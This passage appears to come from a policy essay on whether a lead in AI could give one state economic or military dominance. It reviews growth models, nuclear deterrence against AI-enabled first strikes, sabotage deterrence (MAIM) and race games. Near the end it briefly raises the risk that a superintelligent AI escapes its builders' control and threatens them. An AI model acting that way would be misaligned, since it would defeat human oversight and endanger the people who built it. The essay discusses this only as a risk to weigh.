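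Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" is a package of measures that restrict the leader's chips and supply chains, slow its research and limit its reinvestment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

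| Policy | AI progress reinforces itself | AI progress does not reinforce itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does little against self-reinforcing progress because it leaves the cause of the divergence in place. Strong denial worked in about a quarter of these runs when the follower acted much earlier. The much better results in the right-hand column come from only about 80 runs.

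Sytsma models the policies as parameter changes and does not address how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose them. The follower would need to control something the leader could not replace. China's dominance in critical minerals might give it that leverage if the United States were ahead, and the chip supply chain might give the American side leverage if China were ahead.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

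These percentages depend on how often the computer picked each value, so they don't mean that a decisive lead has about a 50% chance of making one side 100 times richer. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values take up 0.50 of that 0.80 range, so about 62.5% of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress from the start. Within the ranges for the other parameters, any positive *a* makes the lead grow. Most runs therefore diverged because of the range chosen for *a*.

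The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive *a*, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. The overall figure therefore depends on the probability of self-reinforcing progress, which the simulations cannot determine. It would be 13% if that probability were 10%, and about 70% if it were 90%.

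The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. He then assumes that half of this progress affects the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after copying. If only a tenth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and 41% of the draws would be positive.

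A run could also count as divergent without the leader coming to dominate. Between 16% and 38% of the runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Many income differences between countries today are larger than that.

Sytsma's model leaves out several things that could change the outcome. Nobody goes to war to stop the leader, and followers cannot form new alliances in response to it, though Davidson's trade objection suggests that combining their economies could matter a great deal. AI systems always do what their owners intend, so the model excludes the endings in which AI itself takes over. Catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some leads that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size. He makes no claim about whether economic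 dominance would bring military or political control.

The model is more useful for identifying what to watch. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast countries put AI to use, how much of the resulting income they spend on hardware, and how much their AI improves through use. If these are low and AI does not speed up its own development, a large lead in model quality is likely to fade.

### A second Great Divergence

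The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, asks whether AI could cause a second one. It collects estimates of how much AI will add to output over ten years. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9% to 1.6%, and one of the highest is 20% to 45%. These estimates assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that the economy would grow by 45% or more a year if machines could do every task.

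The two 45% figures have very different implications for the US share of world output. If the United States gained 45% over ten years from AI and no other country gained anything, its share would rise from 25% to about 33%, well short of the half that Davidson's argument requires. If it grew by 45% every year while the others stood still, its share would pass half in about three years. One country could therefore outgrow the rest quickly only in the second case, which the White House economists mostly set aside because their analysis doesn't cover AGI.

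The paper compares countries' current positions but does not answer its own question. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. It also promotes the Trump administration's AI policies. Some of its figures are evidence against a runaway American lead. Seven countries had models among the world's top 200 in 2025, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the frontier. The United States accounted for 19% of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

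### What late adoption could cost poorer countries

Poorer countries could fall far behind even if no government tried to dominate them. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates the cost with a model in which people do some tasks and machines do the rest:

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)ᶠ × (*L*/(1 − *f*))¹⁻ᶠ

As machines do a larger fraction of tasks, output depends less on the number of workers and more on the number of machines. An economy can keep adding machines, so growth speeds up. In the main scenario, the richest economies and China automate over 15 years and end up growing by 18% a year. Other countries follow the same path ten years later.

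A fixed delay reduces income more when growth is faster. A country ten years behind has an income about 18% lower than it would have had without the delay if growth is 2% a year, and about 80% lower if growth is 18%. The whole scenario gives roughly the same 80% loss after 25 years for the 5.4 billion people in the countries that are behind. Each year these countries cut from the delay would be worth about $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of current annual world output.

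Low wages are one reason to expect automation to reach poor countries later. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle who pays that worker $65,000 would save $15,000, but an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. In the model, if machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country and the cost of machines halves every three years, the delay is about ten years. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but they have taken much longer to use new technologies as intensively.

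Coefficient Giving funds work on economic development, and the essay's author makes grants to help poorer countries catch up, so a large estimate supports the case for that work. The result depends heavily on robots learning to do most physical jobs. If AI automated only office work, countries with many young workers could specialise in physical production and sell it to the leaders. On the other hand, the model assumes that every country eventually automates as fully as the richest, which may be too optimistic. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

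This is a different kind of gap from the one in Davidson's equation. Once every country has automated and grows at 18%, incomes stay at a ratio of roughly five to one, and the poorer countries end up much richer than they are now. They could still lose independence, because countries far ahead of them would own the machines and could decide who may buy them.

### Economists who expect no explosion

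Most economists do not expect growth anywhere near 18%. The March 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares forecasts from 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private medium-term forecasts of about 2%.

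The respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it a 14% chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, and the median AI expert 5.3%. If the rest of the world grew by 2% a year, the United States' share of world output would rise from a quarter to half in about 75 years at the economists' rate and about 35 at the AI experts' rate, which in either case would leave other countries plenty of time to respond.

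Growth could stay this low despite very capable AI because some work would still slow down the rest. If AI eliminates eight hours of a ten-hour project, the other two hours still limit the speedup to a factor of five, however good the AI becomes. Regulation, construction, physical experiments and customers who prefer human service could all limit growth in this way. People who expect explosive growth think AI will eventually take over nearly all of that work too.

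The survey ended in February 2026, before much of the year's progress in AI. But faster progress alone may not change the economists' minds. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

Growth statistics may also be slow to settle the dispute. The Council of Economic Advisers points out that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies bought in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI follows that pattern, a country could have machines building more machines years before its national accounts showed much change.

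## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country whose economy outgrew the rest of the world's still could not safely invade a rival that could destroy its cities. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they cannot make its government give up its nuclear weapons. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a state this small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's own nuclear forces now make it fairly safe from invasion.

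Fearon compares a great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. A serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. AI could give the leader a richer economy and better conventional weapons without changing which side would accept more risk. To conquer a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would first have to take away the rival's ability to retaliate.

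### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. This capability depends on how many weapons would survive and reach their targets, so a small, well-hidden arsenal can deter better than a large, exposed one.

In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described how states protect their nuclear weapons. The United States has bombers, as well as missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also move missiles between hiding places on large trucks. Every nuclear state also needs a command system to detect an attack, keep leaders in touch with their forces and deliver the order to fire.

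An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival launches them, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also try to disable the rival's command system or shoot down the missiles in flight. It would probably attempt all three, since a good missile defence could intercept a few weapons that survived the first strike.

### How complete success would have to be

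Suppose 20 weapons survive a first strike, and missile defence has a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table shows how this chance changes with other numbers of weapons and better defences.

| Surviving weapons | Each stopped with probability 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
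| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The outcomes for different weapons may not be independent. A defence might have a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that lets all 20 weapons through. Each weapon would still have a 95% chance of being stopped, but the chance of escaping all damage would be 95%, rather than the 36% it would be if the outcomes were independent. A government could not rule out such a flaw in a system it had never tried against a real attack.

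Submarines make a nearly successful attack on a nuclear arsenal especially dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If one with a full load escaped, a defence that stopped 95% of its warheads would let ten through on average.

Strategists disagree about whether an imperfect ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons would be useful. Most academics think that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do intolerable harm, so destroying the rest would achieve little. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", which rests on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If its leaders believed they could limit the damage that much, they could make more credible threats in a crisis. AI might therefore improve the leading state's bargaining position well before it made possible a first strike that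 left the enemy unable to retaliate.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. American ones have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen for them, but submarines are very quiet and the ocean is getting noisier. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide under water because neither crew can hear the other (Stefanick, *Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025).

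AI could combine faint clues to a submarine's location from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellite radar that might pick up a wake. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. The attacker would need to know where all the submarines were at the same moment and destroy them within minutes.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario, not a prediction, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, sensing would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retired. The paper gives one way this might start. AI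 could help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. The search had not produced a confirmed breakthrough when the paper was written.

Even a century of progress would not be enough by itself to find a rival's missile submarines. Some signal from the submarine would have to travel far enough for a sensor to detect it, and the leading state would have to spread sensors across whole oceans, including waters where its rival could sabotage them. The rival would also have to improve its ways of hiding submarines more slowly than the leader improved its ways of finding them. It could jam the sensors, for instance, or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai,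 beyond the reach of enemy navies.

Published assessments disagree about whether new technology will make missile submarines easier to find. Of quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to these submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, because a navy can use new sensors and drones more easily to guard its own submarines near home than to hunt another country's across an ocean. However, the Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), which looked 30 years ahead, concluded that the submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. Asia Times reports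 a forecast that the oceans could become transparent as early as the mid-2030s. China has a research programme called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) warned a US congressional commission that there is little public information about it.

The sceptics' timescales depend on how fast research proceeds. If AI made undersea research ten times faster, thirty years' worth would take three. That would help a great deal if the obstacle to detecting submarines is poor engineering, but much less if a quiet submarine gives off too little signal that travels through water, because research can't increase what the submarine emits.

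An American lead would probably endanger China's submarines more than a Chinese lead would endanger America's. Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect, according to Stefanick, so they stay in defended waters near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can threaten any force hunting them. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, when they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open Atlantic. But even in 1985, when it had 96 attack submarines compared with 50 in 2022, it could not have carried out a splendid first strike.

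### Finding mobile launchers

Missile trucks seem a better target for AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing could help train a recognition system. The attacker could bombard the whole area where a truck might be, so AI would not have to locate it exactly. Better tracking would make that area smaller.

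The area an attacker must search for a mobile missile grows quickly after the last sighting. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to ten kilometres away after ten minutes, which gives a search area of about 300 square kilometres. If the truck drove twice as fast, or the sighting was twice as old, the area would be four times as large. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but speed remains an easy form of protection. Crews can also hide under nets, bridges and clouds, or send out decoy trucks. In a crisis, their government could shoot down the satellites tracking them. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that researchers have greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assume the crews would not make the best use of their mobility.

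AI can also help the crews hide. A 2019 commentary by RAND researchers in War on the Rocks suggested that deception might be AI's most important military use. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which describes its assessment as preliminary, includes hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions.

An attack would have the best chance of succeeding if it came as a surprise. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* points out that Russia and China keep many of their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them into hiding only when they expect trouble. A surprise attacker would therefore have fewer hidden launchers to find. A government that feared such an attack could keep more launchers on the road, though this would cost more and cause more accidents.

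### Missile defence and the price of an interceptor

Missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived an initial attack. Missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in about 30 minutes, at some 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys along with their warheads. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of success. If they fail independently, firing four at each warhead gives about a 96% chance of stopping it, but the interceptors run out after eleven warheads.

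*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making weapons cheaper for the leading state. It uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the spending race. If AI cut the leader's cost to $100,000 per interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader would win. It could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in space, along with radar satellites to find submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks this could become possible by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

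Pimpale's example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only bring it down to the price of the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs would also have to drop by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that much of the price of parts is the cost of designing and testing them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its materials may cost a few thousand. His forecast holds only if something similar is true of almost everything in an interceptor.

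He also relies on satellites to find submarines, by detecting their wakes with radar or their hulls with lasers. Sanchez examined sensors in space and found that they would not help, so this part of the plan looks weaker than the part about costs.

The rival could respond by building more missiles and decoys, or by using weapons that bypass missile defence. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's cities in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. The leading state would have to stop all these methods too. Its defences would also take years to build, and its rivals would see the work and have time to prepare.

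### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, radars, underground bunkers and flying command posts. AI could make the mobile ones easier to track. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, some of which are 700 metres underground, because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them.

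Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help a state overcome nuclear deterrence. Even a successful attack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the other side's weapons before it repaired its communications. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, since anyone who discovered the malware might think a nuclear attack had begun. Pimpale doubts that AI could hack a warning system outright but thinks it might confuse operators or make them distrust what they see.

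Governments can protect the most important systems by disconnecting them from all outside networks. Fearon proposes combining strong encryption for launch orders with printed tables of random codes, which would still work if AI broke the mathematics behind the encryption. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 make that possibility harder to dismiss.

Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are killed. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for this situation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond. Such arrangements make an attack on the leadership less useful, but delegating launch authority also makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

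### Could a superintelligence solve all of this?

People who expect AI to become superintelligent can answer any countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He therefore looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out. A first strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together, so an AI could not reliably calculate the strike's chance of success.

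Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike may be beyond any possible computer, especially if the defender adds decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

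Fearon argues more convincingly that an attacker could never be certain of success than that success is impossible. That uncertainty may be enough to deter an attack. The president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on an AI system to have found every Chinese one, with no way to check beforehand. But Fearon's judgment that such an attack is unlikely rests on guesses about leaders as well as machines, and a leader who already expected to lose everything might take the risk.

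### Real and feared vulnerability

A government may not know whether its weapons are vulnerable. Its response will depend on what it believes.

| | Owner thinks its weapons are safe | Owner fears they are not |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons are safe** | Deterrence continues much as before | An arms race and riskier launch procedures, although no attack would have worked |
| **Weapons are vulnerable** | The leader has a secret opportunity | The owner hurries to build decoys and launchers, or loosens its control of them |

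After workshops in 2017, RAND researchers warned that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to track enemy missiles could substantially undermine a state's sense of security, as Government Executive (2018) reported. A frightened government might launch on the first warning of an attack, without waiting for an explosion to confirm it, or might attack first while it still could. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states will take fewer risks of this kind with AI if they are confident in their ability to retaliate. It also describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does. During such a period, the leading state might overestimate its ability to carry out a first strike while its rival panicked about the same ability.

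A secret opportunity to attack would most likely come from software. New satellites and underwater sensors are hard to hide, but Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at analysing data the United States already had. The advantage could end quickly once the rival suspected it, since nets and decoy trucks need neither advanced AI nor years of development. The leader would have to discover the opportunity, convince itself that it was real and attack before the rival responded. The three-month lead in Bostrom's example might be long enough for that, but not for building a new missile defence.

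A lasting advantage would require the leader to beat each new countermeasure for years. Pimpale gives the best reason to think it could, which is that a rival that spends more on each missile than the leader spends to stop it will eventually fall behind. His remedies for the weaker side include more weapons and arms-control treaties, though he doubts that a leader would agree to a treaty. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience and on countering AI-enabled weapons, a strategy that does not depend on winning the race to AGI.

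### Winning a war and getting one's way

Even a fully successful first strike would not guarantee control of the defeated country. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argues that the United States failed in Iraq and Afghanistan because it could not impose the kind of government it wanted, not because it lacked military capacity. He expects AI to make imposing a government harder in one respect, because people may resist more fiercely if they suspect that every message from the occupier is machine-made propaganda.

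Weisiger also doubts that intelligence alone wins battles. Germany conquered France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes, but French and British generals could have cut that force off if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. Drones have been very effective in Ukraine, but both sides have responded with jamming and nets. An army that relied on AI would lose machines constantly, so it could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

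In most wars, each side commits only part of its strength. The Taliban cared more about Afghanistan than the United States did and could outlast a much richer enemy. But a country's will to fight depends partly on its losses. If machines did most of the fighting and policing, an occupier could stay for decades without losing many soldiers. The state with the AI lead might also want much less than the United States wanted in Afghanistan. Shutting down another country's data centres takes far less control than giving it a new political system.

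Nuclear deterrence works better against conquest than against smaller demands. Fearon thinks AI could help a state take territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, which exposes them.

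Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others have no nuclear-armed submarines for the state leading in AI to find, so they would have to rely on their conventional forces, the burden of occupying them, or an ally willing to risk nuclear war for them.

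## How rivals might respond before the lead is decisive

A state that fears what a rival will be able to do with AI could act early by sabotaging the rival's programme, going to war to stop it, racing harder or trying to negotiate. Any of these could happen even if a disarming first strike turned out to be impossible, because governments act on what they expect. The state that is behind has the strongest reason to act early when it can still hurt the leader but expects to lose that ability soon.

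### The commitment problem

War is wasteful, so two governments that agreed about how a war would end could both gain by settling without one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to settle. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and may bluff. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future power. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift of power can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything.

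Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period would take both prizes. The follower would win that war with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, minus the damage the war does to it. By the second period, the leader's AI will have reduced the follower's probability of winning to 0.1, and the leader could then cut the follower's share to about 0.1. To prevent a war in the first period, the leader can offer at most that period's whole prize, so waiting gives the follower no more than 1 + 0.1, or 1.1. The follower therefore attacks only if the damage from war is less than 0.3.

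Both states would do better if the leader could guarantee the follower a larger share later. For example, if war would do the follower 0.1 worth of damage, a guaranteed 0.3 in the second period would make waiting as good as fighting. But by then the follower is weak, and nothing forces the leader to give it more than 0.1. The follower foresees this, so it attacks, even though neither state has lied or miscalculated.

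The risk of nuclear war can deter the follower from attacking even when it expects a shift this large. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10 for the follower, an attack with a 4% chance of starting one carries an expected loss of 0.4, and the follower waits. Doubt about whether AI will change the balance also favours waiting. Suppose the follower sees only a 50% chance that it will, and expects to keep a share of 0.7 if it does not. Waiting is then worth up to 1.4, so the follower would gain nothing by attacking even if war caused no losses.

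These numbers are invented, and they describe a state as one person. A ruler who expects the leading state to overthrow him might accept losses among his own people that would deter a government with more to lose.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the follower's reasons for attacking could help keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start with covert operations that spoil a training run and go as far as physically damaging data centres. In their view, expecting this response would deter governments from making the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

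As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lays out the argument, China would sabotage an American superintelligence project rather than let the United States disempower it, and the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war, so it would not build superintelligence on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply this logic in the other direction in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they imagine China on the verge of superintelligence and the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

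MAIM is both a description and a recommendation, and IAPS warns that critics have confused the two. The description is that the great powers can already sabotage one another and would do so. The recommendation is that governments should make this standoff more stable, so that the United States and China raise their capabilities slowly and together. A reader could accept the description and still think the recommendation is dangerous.

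In the two-period example, sabotage risks less than war. Suppose it has a 25% chance of stopping the shift in power, in which case the follower keeps a share of 0.7 in the second period instead of 0.1. The expected gain is 0.25 × 0.6, or 0.15. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10, sabotage is worthwhile only when its chance of starting one is below 1.5%. A cyberattack that nobody can trace might meet that condition, but missile strikes on the territory of a nuclear power probably would not. Such a cyberattack is therefore the most believable form of sabotage, but it is also the least likely to stop a large programme for long.

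### Visibility, red lines and escalation

The RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that a threat to attack a rival's AI program is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. The threat could also make a state hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck, it might be able to block the strike.

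Mazarr thinks the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so a government unsure what its enemy was doing could wait. Under MAIM, a government must act before its rival succeeds. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side searches the other's research for signs of danger.

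Announcing exactly what a government will not tolerate may do little to reduce the confusion, argues Karl Mueller of RAND in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A precise red line makes a threat more believable, but the rival also learns how close it can safely go. Mueller adds that a leader trying to deter sabotage cannot punish an attack it cannot trace. If it threatens only to damage the saboteur's AI in return, a state that is losing the race may willingly sacrifice its weaker programme to cripple the stronger one. These difficulties make sabotage more likely, which supports MAIM as a description, but they also make the consequences of sabotage harder to control, which counts against MAIM as a recommendation.

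As an alternative, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also watch each other closely, keep pace with each other in AI, and make their societies and data centres harder to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer either state total dominance. He admits that this would change if there were a clear threshold.

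Stronger defences would avoid the commitment problem that the promises would run into. In the two-period example, if the leader dispersed and hardened its data centres enough to cut the follower's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55, fighting would be worth at most 1.1 to the follower. It would then have no reason to attack, even if war did it no harm. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would also preserve the government's options.

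Making AI infrastructure more resilient conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can do serious damage. Mueller discusses deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure other states, but notes that this would be physically and politically difficult because several private companies own most of it and much of it has backups. A government therefore has to decide whether it worries more about an unprovoked attack on its data centres or about rivals who attack because they feel helpless.

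### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the choices facing the United States and China as a series of games that assign each outcome a payoff. In the simplest game, cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each make their best choice end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. The two countries could then work together to prevent that spread.

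Another RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), gives a formula for when cooperation can last. In it, two countries develop AGI either carefully or at an accelerated pace. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AI. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to *x*.

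Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 1 | Payoffs if *c* is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.6 for that country, 3.4 for the careful one | 4.6 for that country, 1.4 for the careful one |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, although they would each get 6 if both were careful. When *c* is 3, each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Both countries being careful and both accelerating are then stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes about the other. Being careful becomes the best response to a careful rival when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 1.6 in this example.

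At the higher cost, both countries still accelerate only because Abraham and colleagues assume that one country's haste creates all of the danger, so a country gains no safety by holding back while its rival races. They suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. If a second country's haste added another 3 to the cost, each country would get 0 when both accelerated. A country that held back while its rival accelerated would get 1.4, so it should hold back even then.

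Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, both countries earn income from ordinary AI. Suppose *c* is 1 and this income per round is 1 each if both are careful, 0.8 each if both accelerate, and 1.2 for a country that accelerates alone. The countries agree to be careful, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 to a country and cheating is worth about 12.7. With a 70% chance, keeping it is worth 6.4 and cheating 6.6. The agreement therefore fails once AGI seems imminent, which is a reason to make one early and to expect trouble later.

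This threat of punishment works only if each country can tell when the other has cheated. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the danger. Real governments would have to agree on how large *c* is, and disagreement about that might prevent a deal. Tabletop exercises don't fix the payoffs in advance, because the players decide what they are willing to risk.

### Do the reasons for racing count against it?

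A decisive lead would make the difference between *A* and *B* enormous, so the formula seems to rule out cooperation unless the danger is also enormous. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger would be enormous. Like those who want the United States to race, they accept that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. From these premises, they argue that the racer would have to overcome three dangers.

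Rivals might respond with war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the leading state's AI project before it succeeds, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not escalate. The leading state could avoid this risk if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. It could also try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably have to be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leading state might lose.

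If the project survives, the state that owns it still has to control the AI it produces. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, and Katzke and Futerman think the theoretical risk of losing control is highest in that case. Even an obedient superintelligence could let a small group take over the state that built it, as Cass-Beggs and da Mota also warn. A democracy that raced to protect itself from a foreign dictatorship might therefore become a dictatorship itself.

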